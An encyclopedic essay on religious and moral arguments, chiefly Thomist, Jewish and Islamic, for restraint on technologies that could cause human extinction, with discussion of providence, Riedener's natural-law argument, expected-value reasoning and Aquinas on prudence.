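# Religious and moral arguments for restraint on technologies that could destroy humanity

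## Providence, prudence and the power to end human life

Religious thinkers and institutions have argued on religious and moral grounds for restraint on technologies that could end human life or permanently ruin its future, including nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, climate engineering and artificial intelligence. They draw on the much older ideas of prudence, pride, duty and providence (God's care for the world and direction of its history). Not all religious arguments favour caution, and some believers have concluded from God's care that the worst cannot happen.

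### The change of 1945

On 16 July 1945 the United States exploded the first atomic bomb, near Alamogordo in New Mexico, and less than a month later it dropped another on Hiroshima. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American journalist Jonathan Schell counted some fifty thousand warheads in the world, with about 1.6 million times the explosive yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Schell complained that American and Soviet leaders mixed up four outcomes of a nuclear war: the annihilation of the warring nations, the destruction of civilization, the extinction of mankind and the extinction of all life. He supposed that each would call for its own political response.

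Extinction also involves a loss beyond the deaths it causes. Schell imagined a substance that sterilised everyone on earth but did no other harm. Nobody would die early, yet no later generations would be born and the species would disappear.

The German philosopher Günther Anders had written about the same power a generation before. Compact's *Gunther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* recounts that he dated a "New Age" from the day of Hiroshima and also called it the "Last Age", because the bomb would always threaten the earth from then on. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), Anders wrote that mankind as a whole had become "killable". If mankind were killed, the past would be lost too, because nobody would be left to remember it.

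Anders thought that people could now make more than they could imagine. A person can repent of one murder and perhaps picture ten, he wrote, but destroying a hundred thousand people causes no difficulty, because no one can feel deaths on that scale and so feeling does not hold anyone back. He concluded that no group of politicians or soldiers could claim special competence over the end of the world, since everyone was equally unable to grasp it. He also concluded that disarmament would never be complete, because even if governments stopped testing bombs, stopped making them and destroyed every one, people would still know how to build them. All people could do was resolve never to use the weapons, and each generation would have to renew that resolution.

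The date of 1945 needs some qualification. The philosopher Émile Torres, in Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023), finds that hardly anyone connected the bombs of that year with extinction. People saw them as bigger weapons that might wreck civilization. Fear for the species spread in the mid-1950s, after the invention of the far more powerful hydrogen bomb and the American Castle Bravo test, which exploded with two and a half times the expected force and scattered radioactive particles around the globe. Some critics doubt that even these weapons could kill everyone. Brian Martin argued in *The fate of extinction arguments* that Schell's case for extinction through nuclear war does not stand up. If Martin is right, 1945 began a period in which human beings were still acquiring the means to end their history. The moral question remains either way, because it applies to any technology that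 could end human history, including ones that nobody has built yet.

### Extinction, existential risk and restraint

Human-made extinction is the end of the human species as a result of human action, whether intended or not. In 1959 the theatre critic Kenneth Tynan coined "omnicide" for the murder of everyone, but an accident with a weapon or a laboratory organism could have the same result.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as a collapse that some people survive but from which civilization never recovers. According to the intellectual historian Thomas Moynihan in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. People can disagree about what counts as "potential." In *How religious and non-religious people view the apocalypse* (2017),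 Torres explains the term using the example of a catastrophe that prevents people from reaching a "posthuman" civilization of technologically enhanced beings. Many religious people would not consider missing that future a loss, but the broader definition still allows them to share the concern about existential risk.

Restraint means abstaining from a technology, delaying it, slowing it or limiting its use because of the harm it could do, and someone can favour one of these without favouring the others. A state abstains if it could build nuclear weapons but never does. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere limited one use of the weapons but did not restrict arsenals. Delay was an option in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller feared that a fission bomb might ignite the earth's atmosphere. The work went ahead, although Moynihan notes that scientists later concluded more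 research had been needed to rule out the danger.

### Providence in the monotheistic traditions

The theologian David Fergusson, in *Providence* (2022), describes providence as God's benevolent oversight, provision and purpose in directing the natural world, history and each individual life. The Latin *providentia* means looking ahead, and *prudentia*, prudence, is a shortened form of the same word. In the tradition of Aristotle and the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, prudence is the virtue of judging well what to do here and now. It differs from timidity and may require acting fast. Much of the argument over dangerous technology depends on how much God leaves to human foresight.

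Theologians often divide providence into general and special. General providence is the order of nature, such as the cycle of days and seasons, which God promises Noah in Genesis will last as long as the earth. Special providence consists of particular acts, such as parting the Red Sea or answering a prayer. Someone who trusts the promise to Noah to keep the climate within bounds relies on general providence, while someone who expects God to stop a missile launch relies on special providence. The twentieth-century Swiss theologian Karl Barth objected to a sharp division because he held that God had ordered the whole cosmos towards redemption.

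Aquinas taught that God, the primary cause, works through secondary causes, which are created things and people with real powers of their own. Fergusson compares this to a hand cutting bread with a knife, where both the hand and the knife do the cutting. If Aquinas is right, a treaty or a careful engineer may be the means by which God preserves the world, and it makes no sense to ask whether God or the engineer prevented a disaster. His view lies between two others. Occasionalists, among them some Islamic theologians, held that God directly causes every event and that natural causes only appear to do anything. Deists tended to believe that God set up the order of the world and does not steer each event in it.

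The same doctrine covers bad actions. *Providence*, an evangelical statement from Christianity Today, gives the example of Joseph, whose brothers sold him into slavery. Their purpose was evil, but God intended the same act for good, so that Joseph could later save the family from famine. Theologians have long disagreed about whether God wills such acts or only permits them. Orthodox theologians, following Maximus the Confessor and John of Damascus, distinguish what God wills from what he permits. John Calvin, the sixteenth-century reformer, held that God actively rules every event in detail, but that the people who do evil are to blame for it. The Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina proposed that God knows what every free creature would do in any circumstances and chose this world with that knowledge, so that people act freely and God still gets the outcome he intends. A theologian who thinks God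 permits much that he does not want can more easily accept that a catastrophe could be wholly humanity's fault.

Jewish and Muslim thinkers have debated similar points. The twelfth-century Jewish philosopher Maimonides held that humans are the only creatures on earth that God watches over as individuals, and that he watches over each person according to how far their intellect has developed. In Islam, the Ash'arite school taught that God creates every human act and the person merely "acquires" it. Their opponents, the Mu'tazilites, held that people produce their own acts, since otherwise God could not justly punish them.

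All three religions also teach that history is heading toward a definite end. The Christian creeds affirm the Second Coming, the return of Christ to judge the living and the dead. Muslims await resurrection and a day of judgment, and traditional Judaism looks forward to a messianic age and the resurrection of the dead. Because believers expect human beings to take part in these events, extinction is a theological problem as well as a practical one.

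Buddhist and Confucian thought have no God who governs events. In Buddhism, actions have consequences through karma and every event arises from conditions, but nobody steers the process towards a goal. Confucian writers speak of Heaven, which in early texts can grant and withdraw a ruler's mandate, but they do not describe a creator who guides history to a promised end. The philosopher Xunzi, in the third century BC, taught that Heaven keeps a constant course whether the ruler is good or wicked, so order and disorder depend on how people respond. A Buddhist or Confucian case for restraint therefore has to start from the harm of an action or from what people owe one another, and it does not face the worry that God may already have taken care of the matter.

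### What a tradition can contribute

Advice about technology can draw on a religious tradition for premises, tested judgment or motives. People often mix these up, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

A religious argument for restraint may start from the premise that God has entrusted human life to human beings, who may not throw it away. Stefan Riedener's *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* also draws its premises from a religious tradition, considering existential risk from within the thought of Aquinas. Somebody who rejects the premises of such an argument has no reason to accept its conclusion, unless a secular premise can support the same conclusion.

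Tested judgment is what communities have learned from long experience about how people go wrong, for instance through pride or haste. An atheist can use it, as a doctor may use an old remedy without accepting the theory behind it. It is a weaker guide to new dangers, and no community has experienced its own extinction. Moynihan points out that Aristotle believed people had already discovered everything valuable and useful, and someone who believes this will not look for dangers without precedent. People can learn from tradition what kind of person ignores a danger, but they can learn much less from it about how large the danger is.

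Religion may also move people to make the sacrifices needed now to protect the future. In *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk* (2022), a Catholic priest suggests that this could be faith's greatest contribution. In his view, people without religious belief struggle to explain why distant generations should matter to them, while Christians already feel in communion with the distant past and could learn to extend that feeling to the future. This is a psychological claim, and only evidence about how believers behave could settle it. Faith could also motivate people strongly but towards the wrong actions. The priest's remedy is to combine trust in providence with an awareness that human choices could now destroy the future.

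### How the idea of extinction arrived

People who believe that providence will bring the human story to its proper end may find extinction hard even to imagine. Torres argues that this was so in the Christian West for some fifteen centuries. Ancient Greeks such as Xenophanes had pictured floods that wiped out all human life, but they thought humanity would always return in the next cycle. Christianity, on this account, ruled out even temporary extinction, for two reasons. Each human being was immortal, so humanity, the sum of all human beings, must be immortal too. And God's plan, with its final judgment, could not unfold without people. Permanent extinction became thinkable only in the nineteenth century, when religion lost its hold on educated people and physicists worked out that the sun would eventually burn out.

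The argument from immortality is not enough to establish Torres's conclusion, because immortal souls could continue to exist after the human species had disappeared from the earth. God's plan for history is the better explanation, because it requires people to be alive at the end of history.

Moynihan agrees that the idea is recent and distinguishes apocalypse from extinction. An apocalypse has a moral meaning because it completes God's justice or renews creation. After extinction, the universe carries on with nobody left to find meaning in it. Anders drew the same contrast when he titled an essay *Apocalypse without Kingdom*.

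In the 80,000 Hours interview *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, however, Moynihan said that religiosity "is not the key". In his account, the deeper obstacle was the principle of plenitude, the assumption that whatever can happen will happen, again and again. On that assumption, nature never loses a species for good. The Roman poet Lucretius did not believe in providence and expected the world to perish, yet he too held that no kind of creature could have a last member. Fossils did much to discredit the principle, as did Dollo's law, the evolutionary rule that organisms never return to an earlier state. Kritika Maheshwari's review of Moynihan's *X-Risk* explains that this law would make extinction irreversible even in a universe that repeats its conditions.

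Belief in providence did have an effect of its own, which the medieval evidence shows most clearly. Around 1300, Islamic and Christian philosophers began to reason about how God could have made the world differently, and theologians such as William of Ockham considered a world without any human minds. They trusted in God's goodness, so they were sure he would never make such a world. In practice, this certainty had the same effect as being unable to imagine one, because nobody takes precautions against an event he is certain God will not allow.

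According to the New Books Network's summary of Lydia Barnett's *After the Flood* (2019), Protestant and Catholic writers from the late sixteenth to the early eighteenth century used the story of Noah to show how human sin could wreck the world. This corrects any claim that religion hid the possibility of human-made catastrophe, but it is weaker evidence against the claim about extinction, since Noah and his family survive. In *Elites Against Extinction* (2021), Tyler Harper criticizes Moynihan for presenting the history of thought about extinction as a triumph of Enlightenment reason while leaving out the eugenics movement, many of whose leaders worried about the end of the species. Harper does not dispute what Moynihan says about religion.

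The written record is also limited as evidence because, as Moynihan grants, most human thoughts have left no trace. When asked, in effect, what would refute him, he said it would take a text from 300 BC with as much insight into humanity's future as a modern specialist has. That is a very demanding test, and ordinary people may have feared a final end long before any philosopher wrote about it.

### Four claims from providence

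Four claims drawn from providence bear directly on whether to hold a technology back:

- God will prevent any catastrophe that would end human history.
- Human effort cannot change what God has already settled.
- Humanity's survival so far shows that God protects it.
- A person may do what is right and leave the results to God.

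## Religious reasons why causing human extinction would be wrong

The four claims from providence concern how believers should respond to a possible catastrophe, but do not address why it would be wrong for people to cause one. Killing everyone would be wrong because it is killing, but that does not explain what is wrong with extinction beyond the deaths. In 2021, Riedener tried to explain this with premises from Aquinas. He chose Aquinas because there is no single Christian moral doctrine, and he thinks Christians can accept Aquinas's core ideas even if they reject many of the ways he applied them.

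Riedener limits the argument to cases in which humanity dies out as a direct result of its own actions, before any other intelligence takes its place. He also treats humanity as a single collective agent, an assumption he admits is controversial.

### Riedener's premises

In numbered form, the argument runs as follows:

1. God governs the universe by a rational plan, and the natural inclinations of creatures show what he intends for them.
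2. Human inclinations include having and raising children, so humanity as a whole has a duty to continue the species.
3. Extinction would end all chance of fulfilling this duty or any other human purpose. Human-made extinction would therefore be a total moral failure of the species (natural law).
4. Pride means reaching for powers that belong to God, and power over life and death is one of them.
5. If people died out through a technology they could not control, they would have overestimated their own power, with a life-and-death decision on a vast scale as the result. Human-made extinction would therefore be an enormous act of pride (humility).
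6. Humans are the only bodily creatures in God's image. Human-made extinction would therefore destroy the most valuable part of the physical creation (the value of humanity).
7. Someone who causes a death through lack of due care is guilty of it, even without intending it.
8. People may accept a harmful side effect only if the good they seek is proportionate to the harm and they have no safer way to get it.
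9. Measures against extinction would take away little of the good that dangerous technologies promise.
10. Humanity must therefore take such measures, and in taking them it avoids doing wrong rather than performing an act of charity.

Aquinas found three kinds of inclination in human beings: to preserve themselves, which they share with all things; to mate and raise young, which they share with other animals; and to know the truth about God, which comes from reason. He assigned the duty to have children to "the multitude" rather than to each person, so that some people could remain celibate. If a few people neglect a duty, others can still carry it out, but after extinction nobody could carry out any duty.

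The premise about life and death comes from Aquinas's discussion of suicide in the *Summa Theologica* (text published by the Thomistic Institute). He argues that life is God's gift and remains in God's power, so a person who takes his own life is like someone who passes judgment in a case that is not his to judge. Riedener extends this argument to preventing people from coming into existence, perhaps "by the million billions".

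Riedener illustrates humanity's special value by comparing a world of flourishing societies with a world that contains one lizard enjoying the sun. A standard utilitarian, who judges actions by the total welfare they produce, sees only a difference of degree between these worlds, but Aquinas would see a difference in kind because nothing in the lizard's world can know God. He also held that the universe needs many kinds of goodness to be perfect, so losing humans, the highest bodily creatures, would damage the whole.

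A Christian can accept some of these considerations without the others. For example, someone may doubt that natural inclinations reveal a divine law and still regard extinction as a loss to the cosmos. Riedener thinks nonreligious people can also accept versions of these considerations, a point he repeats in the book version of the argument, *Human Extinction from a Thomist Perspective* (2021). Such people would need to believe that human beings have a proper role with limits, and that human extinction would matter.

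### From a bad outcome to a duty

Hardly anyone who builds a dangerous technology intends to end the human race, so Riedener has to show that unintended extinction would be wrong too. The doctrine of double effect holds that a harm one may not intend may sometimes be acceptable as a side effect. Its usual source is Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, in which one act both saves the defender and kills the attacker. For Aquinas, the defender must intend only to save himself and acts unlawfully if he uses more force than he needs.

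Aquinas says that killing someone by chance is not a sin, because every sin is voluntary. But he holds that someone who fails to remove a danger he should have removed is "in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide" if a person dies. This applies when he was doing something unlawful, or something lawful without due care. Riedener's example is a driver who speeds through a crosswalk to be on time for a faculty meeting.

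Riedener then argues that reducing the risk of extinction fulfils a negative duty, a duty not to do something wrong. Aquinas allowed people to favour those close to them in works of charity, so a Christian might put a hungry neighbour before people who will live in a thousand years. Riedener replies that this preference does not extend to killing, and that an act that will kill someone in a thousand years is as wrong as one that will kill someone in a month. Generosity elsewhere cannot make up for the danger either. A driver who gives the money for new brakes to the poor still does wrong by driving without brakes. Riedener thinks that trust in providence does not excuse the driver either.

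The comparison to a driver fits people who create the danger better than it fits everyone else. A nurse who has never worked on a weapon is not like the driver. If she donates to research on extinction risks, she helps prevent harm that others might cause, and people normally consider that charity. Riedener's conclusion applies to her only if humanity is a single agent and she shares in its duties. Without that assumption, the argument applies much more strongly to laboratories, companies and governments than to bystanders.

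Scholars also disagree about whether Aquinas would weigh benefits against innocent deaths at all. Weiss (2017), in *Aquinas's opposition to killing the innocent*, argues that the passage on self-defence covers only the killing of a guilty attacker. On this reading, nobody may do what will foreseeably kill an innocent person, whatever their intention or the good that would follow. Weiss cites Aquinas's use of the parable of the wheat and the weeds, in which a farmer leaves the weeds standing to avoid uprooting the wheat. Aquinas concluded that rulers should leave the wicked unpunished when killing them would endanger good people. Macias, of the Autonomous University of Barcelona, also disputes that the principle of double effect comes from Aquinas, and traces the modern principle to later writers who combined his terms with other methods of moral weighing.

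If Weiss is right, no benefit could justify a technology that was likely to cause extinction. Riedener's conclusion would still hold, because the rule about due care would apply to unlikely dangers. That rule is also the part of the argument with the strongest support in Aquinas's writing.

### A worked example, and the utilitarian case

Suppose a new laboratory technique would save ten million lives this century but has one chance in 100,000 of releasing an organism that kills everyone. A safeguard would cut that chance to one in ten million, but installing it would cause a delay during which 100,000 of the ten million people would die.

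The researchers intend only to save lives, so they do not intend any evil. But if they skip the safeguard, they act wrongly by Riedener's standard, because a safer method would give them 99 percent of the benefit. If they install the safeguard, they must still judge whether the benefit is proportionate to the remaining danger.

A utilitarian needs an estimate of how many people could live in the future. Riedener supposes that humanity survives for another billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living for a hundred years. That makes 100 million billion future lives, or 10¹⁷. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point means cutting it by one in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the two gives 10⁹, so this tiny reduction is worth about a billion lives. The same method gives these results for the laboratory:

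| Choice | Lives saved this century | Chance of extinction | Expected loss of future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the technique without the safeguard | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 trillion |
| Use it with the safeguard | 9.9 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 billion |
| Abandon it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The utilitarian has to abandon even the safeguarded technique unless it also lowers some other risk of extinction. A follower of Aquinas could allow it because the researchers have taken due care, but this depends on how he measures the harm. Riedener proposes that Thomists today should judge risky side effects by expected value (how bad an outcome is, multiplied by its probability) or some related idea. If they also count every future life as the utilitarian does, the technique will fail the proportion test too. They can avoid this result by not counting people who never come to exist as victims.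 Riedener gives them some support, since he suspects that Christian love is more about making people happy than about creating happy people. But he counts the missing lives when he describes the scale of the pride.

The two approaches differ more clearly over compensation. If a company carelessly creates a one-in-a-million risk of extinction and then pays for asteroid defences that remove a risk twice as large, the total danger falls, so a utilitarian may approve of the whole package. On Riedener's view, the company has still endangered everyone without due care, and the defences do not excuse it. The two approaches also differ over means. If killing an innocent scientist would lower the risk, a utilitarian presumably ought to do it, whereas a Thomist may not kill, lie or steal for that purpose.

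The utilitarian figure also depends on the assumed number of future lives. The blog post *Christianity & Existential Risk* quotes a more conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ lives, which makes the same reduction in risk worth 100 million lives instead of a billion. If humanity had only a thousand years left, at ten billion people per century, the reduction would be worth about a thousand lives. Riedener's reasons do not weaken if the future is shorter, because the failure of humanity's purpose and the loss of God's image do not depend on how many generations would have followed. A Christian who expects the Second Coming soon could therefore accept all three of Riedener's reasons but find the utilitarian case much weaker.

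In practice, both approaches recommend much the same work, including research on the dangers, efforts for peace and the safety of artificial intelligence. They differ in how they weigh this work against helping the poor. Riedener reports a 2018 survey of leaders in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. They rated work on the far future as 33 times more effective than reducing poverty. Riedener gives no such ratio because he does not put the two on one scale, but he accepts that the duty may take considerable resources away from ordinary charity.

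### Accidental extinction

Natural law most clearly condemns deliberate extinction, for instance if everyone agreed to have no more children. Accidental extinction is harder to condemn. Riedener thinks that letting an asteroid wipe out humanity would be a large-scale moral failure, though perhaps a less grave one than self-destruction. That can be true only if people could have prevented it. An asteroid that nobody could have detected or deflected would also keep humanity from reaching its natural end, but no one would be to blame. So the premises about natural inclinations show that extinction would be bad, but not that anyone who caused it by accident did wrong. Riedener needs the rule about due care to reach that conclusion.

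His argument about pride has a similar gap. He infers from the disaster that people had overestimated their control. But people who correctly judge a risk to be one in a billion could still be unlucky, and bad luck would not make them guilty of pride.

Not all Christians have accepted the natural-law premise. Riedener notes that Paul seemed to prefer that everyone be celibate, and that the Cathars, a medieval sect, considered reproduction evil. A Christian who agreed with them could still object to killing the last generation. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, separates Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state of the world afterwards. The objection to killing concerns Going Extinct, while the premise about God's image concerns Being Extinct. If the last people died peacefully and childless, only an objection to Being Extinct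 would remain.

### Is every small risk a breach of duty?

Almost anything a large society does might have a tiny chance of contributing to extinction. If taking any such chance broke an absolute duty, hardly any research or industry would be permissible.

Aquinas wrote that an unforeseen consequence that follows only by accident and seldom makes an act no better or worse. Riedener says this "can't be right", because throwing stones off a cliff would be wrong even if it might kill someone below in only five percent of cases. He attributes the mistake to Aquinas having no concept of expected value. His argument depends on this departure from Aquinas, since most of the extinction risks that people discuss are improbable.

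Riedener takes a "foreseen" effect to be one that a person knows for certain will follow, but Aquinas's own text may support a broader reading. In the translation Weiss uses, Aquinas condemns, in the same article, someone who thinks of the evil consequences that "can follow" and goes ahead anyway. Scientists and governments have already thought about extinction, so on this reading they could not treat it as an unforeseen accident. But every other danger that anybody has ever imagined would also count as foreseen.

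Requiring due care is a better way to limit risk. Weiss describes a woman who looks around carefully before felling a tree in an isolated forest. She is not guilty if the tree kills a hidden passer-by, but in a residential neighbourhood she would be guilty if she had not checked that the area was clear. Even Weiss's strict reading of Aquinas therefore permits some risk to innocent people. The care required should presumably rise with the number of people in danger, so the acceptable risk of extinction would be extremely small but not zero.

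This weakens the claim that nobody may weigh the duty against other goods. A driver must keep the brakes in order but need not test them every hundred metres, because constant testing would be too great a burden for the little safety it added. The burden of a precaution therefore helps determine how much care is due. Once that level is settled, a person may not fall below it to give more to charity. Riedener's argument is strongest when the safeguard requires little sacrifice, as in the laboratory example, and gives much less guidance when the only safeguard is to give up the technology.

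### Replacement by another intelligence

Riedener leaves open what would follow if humans turned into a non-human artificial intelligence. Torres points out that "human extinction" has several meanings, which can lead to conflicting conclusions about which future would be best. The three considerations conflict here.

Aquinas located God's image in the intellect. If a machine could know the truth about God, it would seem to have the same dignity as humans, and a more perfect form of reason might even make the universe more valuable. But a machine civilization would not fulfill the natural-law duty to continue the species, because Aquinas derived that duty from an inclination to produce offspring that humans share with other animals, and machines would not be offspring in that sense. Riedener also asks whether intervening in the nature of species would be a sin of pride or an exercise of people's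 natural capacities.

Christians have a further reason to oppose replacing humanity with another intelligence. Aquinas thought it fitting for the Son of God to take on human nature, which on his account includes a body. Someone who gives weight to this can hold that no other intelligence, however capable, could adequately replace humans. Whether a machine could be an adequate substitute also depends on whether it could have an intellect in Aquinas's sense, which Riedener's premises do not settle.

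### Jewish premises: multiplying and saving life

Jewish law commands people to continue the human race, based on God's words in Genesis to be fruitful and multiply. *Sefer HaChinukh*, a medieval handbook of the commandments, explains that God wants the world to be settled. Isaiah 45:18 says he formed it to be inhabited. The handbook adds that all the other commandments depend on this one, because God gave the Torah to people and not to angels. Riedener makes a similar point, that survival is the condition for every other human purpose.

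Unlike Aquinas, the rabbis placed the duty to have children on each man. Under the Mishnah, the early collection of rabbinic law, a man may not neglect this duty unless he already has children (*Mishnayos Yevamos Perek 6 Mishnah 6*). The school of Hillel required a son and a daughter. According to the encyclopedia article *Population Ethics*, later commentators feared this minimum was too low to keep the Jewish people in existence.

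The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham, in *Why We “Killed” Yonatan*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the story of Lot's daughters. They believed that everyone else was dead, and they slept with their father so that the human race would continue. Jewish law forbids incest even to save a life, yet the rabbis of the Talmud praised them. Abraham infers that the fear of human extinction "overrides every prohibition". He notes that humanity would have died out if the daughters had done nothing, so his premise applies equally to natural and human-made dangers.

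Riedener, following Aquinas, rejects such exceptions. The story itself suggests a reason for caution, since Lot's daughters mistakenly believed that no other people were alive. A government that wrongly believed it was preventing extinction could use the same principle to excuse any crime. Abraham also argues that the command to multiply lapses when a regime prevents Jews from keeping the commandments, and that it lapsed before the Flood, when God wanted to destroy humanity. On his reading, the value of survival depends on what people do with it.

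Jewish teaching on saving life also takes account of people who have not been born. Sefaria's *Saving a Life is like Saving a World* presents a Mishnah passage in which a court warns witnesses in capital cases that a false witness will answer for the blood of the accused and of all the offspring he would have had. As proof, the court cites Genesis, which uses the plural "bloods" when Cain kills Abel. The passage adds that because all humanity descends from Adam, anyone who destroys one life is like someone who destroys a whole world. It makes lost descendants part of the wrong of killing, without requiring anyone to create as many people as possible. *Nuclear War*, a legal opinion from the Reform movement's Central Conference of American Rabbis (CCAR), notes that some versions of the text speak of any human life and others only of an Israelite's.

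The duty to protect life also limits self-defence. In *Up and Atom*, Grossman (2022) quotes Rabbi Immanuel Jakobovits, who argued that a householder may kill a robber but may not blow up the house with both of them inside. Jakobovits concluded that a defensive war likely to endanger the whole human race "can never be justified". Rabbi Maurice Lamm had taken nearly the opposite view in 1962, arguing that Jews could not surrender their Torah for the sake of peace, even if resistance meant risking death.

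Some writers look for a numerical limit in the Talmud, which says that a government is not culpable for killing one sixth of the population. My Jewish Learning's *Jewish Law and Nuclear Warfare* treats this as an explicit ban on wars that kill more. The Reform rabbis call the sentence cryptic, and note that some commentators apply it to a nation's own soldiers and that the medieval commentator Rashi thought it was about forced labour. The sentence's meaning is too uncertain to support a rule about extinction.

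### Islamic premises: trusteeship and progeny

Muslim writers on the environment often begin with Qur'an 2:30, where God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa* on earth. Kent (2022), in *Saving Truth and Beauty*, translates the word as "steward", which implies a duty of care. The Clear Quran, a modern English translation, uses "successive human authority", which could simply mean that people hold power one generation after another. Supporters of the stewardship reading can also cite verse 33:72, in which the heavens, the earth and the mountains refuse a trust out of fear and humanity accepts it. The essay *The importance of sustainability in The Quran and the Prophet (SAW)’s Sunnah* counts protecting the natural world as part of this trust, and warns that people will answer for it on the day of judgment. Several Islamic institutions worked with the United Nations Environment Programme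 on *Al-Mizan*, a covenant that links environmental problems to Islamic teaching.

Trusteeship is a clearer reason to protect the earth than to prevent human extinction, because a virus that killed every person might leave the forests and oceans in better condition. A Muslim could answer that trustees who destroy themselves have failed in their duty, but Qur'an 2:205 (2:206 in some editions) provides a more direct premise. It condemns a person who gains authority and uses it to destroy "the crops and the progeny", in the translation of Al Hakam, a newspaper of the Ahmadiyya movement. Somebody who ended the human race would destroy all progeny. But the verse describes a ruler who sets out to cause disorder, so a Muslim applying it to careless engineers would need a further premise about negligence, such as the one Aquinas gives for accidental killing.

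## Prudence, wisdom and precaution

A rule against negligence requires due care, but someone still has to judge how much care is due in a given case. Aquinas assigned that judgment to the virtue of prudence. In *Question 47. Prudence, considered in itself*, from New Advent's English text of the *Summa Theologiae*, he adopts Aristotle's definition of it as right reason applied to action. Religious leaders still use the word, and Pope Leo XIV calls for prudence in his encyclical.

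According to Aquinas, a prudent person takes counsel, judges and commands. Taking counsel means considering the possible ways to reach a goal, and commanding means putting the judgment into effect. Commanding is the chief act, so an engineer who works out the right precaution but never takes it is not prudent.

Prudence concerns means, not ends. Aquinas thought people know by natural reason that they should do evil to no one, but need prudence to work out what this requires in a particular situation. Two engineers could agree that humanity must survive and still disagree, after careful thought, about whether to build a particular machine. Aquinas did not expect certainty in such judgments, and in CCEL's *Whether solicitude belongs to prudence?* he repeats Aristotle's advice to seek only as much certainty as each subject allows.

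### The eight parts of prudence

Aquinas gathered eight parts of prudence from Cicero, Aristotle and the Roman writer Macrobius. In New Advent's *Question 48. The parts of prudence*, he compares them to the walls, roof and foundations of a house, because a fully prudent act needs all of them. He defines each part in *Of Each Quasi-integral Part Of Prudence*. In question 53, also on New Advent, he matches the lack of each part with a fault.

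| Part | What the prudent person does | Fault if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Learns from experience what usually happens | Haste |
| Understanding | Sees correctly what is at stake in this case | Negligence or inconstancy |
| Docility | Lets other people teach her, especially experienced ones | Haste |
| Shrewdness | Sizes up a situation quickly on her own | Negligence or inconstancy |
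| Reason | Compares the options and draws sound conclusions | Haste |
| Foresight | Directs what she does now towards a distant end | Negligence or inconstancy |
| Circumspection | Checks whether the means suits the circumstances | Thoughtlessness |
| Caution | Watches for the evil mixed in with a good, and avoids or reduces it | Thoughtlessness |

Aquinas calls foresight the principal part of prudence, because the other parts are needed only to direct an action rightly to its end. Memory is the hardest part to supply when the danger is extinction. Aquinas explains that people have to act on what happens in most cases, which they learn from experience. They have no experience of human extinction, and can remember only near misses and smaller disasters.

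Aquinas argues that prudence requires docility, or willingness to be taught, because particular situations vary without limit and no one can consider them all alone or quickly. Even learned people need teaching in some matters. On that reasoning, the designers of a dangerous technology should listen to people outside their field. Prudence also requires circumspection, or attention to circumstances. Aquinas's example is a man who shows affection to win someone's love, which fails if the other person suspects flattery. Similarly, a government might build a purely defensive weapon that its rival takes for preparation to attack.

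Aquinas's account of caution is hard to apply to extinction risks, because most of them are improbable and he directs caution at evils that happen often. He says that rare and accidental evils are infinite in number, so human reason cannot grasp them all and no one can take precautions against them all, although a prudent person can prepare so as to suffer less harm. This reasoning no longer applies to a particular danger once someone has described it and explained how it would come about, so it does not justify dismissing extinction risks altogether. Preparing to suffer less harm is also no use if nobody survives.

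### Haste, negligence and worry

Aquinas pictures deliberation as a staircase with reason at the top and action at the bottom. The steps are memory of the past, understanding of the present, shrewdness about the outcome, reasoning, and openness to other people's opinions. A hasty person, driven by will or passion, falls down the stairs. Deliberating too slowly can also be a mistake, because the chance to act may pass. Aquinas thinks haste is more directly opposed to good deliberation than slowness is, because slowness at least resembles good deliberation.

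The remaining faults are easy to find in a laboratory. A director who approves an experiment without reading the safety analysis is thoughtless. If he orders a safeguard and cancels it when a rival pulls ahead, he is inconstant, because something attractive has drawn him away from a good purpose. If he means to install the safeguard but never does, he is negligent. Aquinas attributes negligence to the lack of a prompt will (New Advent, *Question 54. Negligence*).

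People can also worry too much about the future. In *Summa Theologiae*, question 55, Aquinas gives the example of someone who frets about the grape harvest in summer, when he should be thinking about the crops. He reads Christ's words about tomorrow as forbidding this kind of worry but not due foresight, and he cites with approval the apostles, who laid in supplies because a famine threatened. The right time to worry is harder to identify for a technology, but if nobody can take an invention back, that time comes before anyone has built it.

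### Timidity, calculation and the precautionary principle

Aquinas treats timidity as a disorder of fear and discusses it under courage. In *Of Fear*, he says that fear is sinful when a person shuns something that reason tells him to endure for the sake of a greater good. It is not sinful to fear an evil that people cannot withstand and would gain nothing by enduring, and extinction is a clear example of such an evil. He also considers fearlessness a vice, and in *Of Fearlessness* he says that people who fear nothing believe, out of pride or a lack of understanding, that harm cannot reach them. A critic who calls a warning timid therefore has to show that the evil is smaller than it looks, or that some greater good requires people to face it.

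Cost-benefit analysis means adding up each option's expected gains and losses and choosing the option with the best balance. A prudent person may use such figures. But an analyst can apply the method to any goal, and Aquinas thought that someone who reasons skilfully towards an evil goal lacks true prudence. The philosopher Alfred Freddoso's notes on the *Summa*, *Treatise on Prudence*, call this false prudence. Aquinas also thought that people need prudence precisely where no fixed procedure leads to the goal. Cost-benefit analysis follows a fixed procedure, so other people can check the result, which is an advantage when the public cannot tell who is wise.

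The precautionary principle is a rule for public decisions. Governments adopted the best-known version at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, where they agreed that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This leaves officials to decide which measures to take. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

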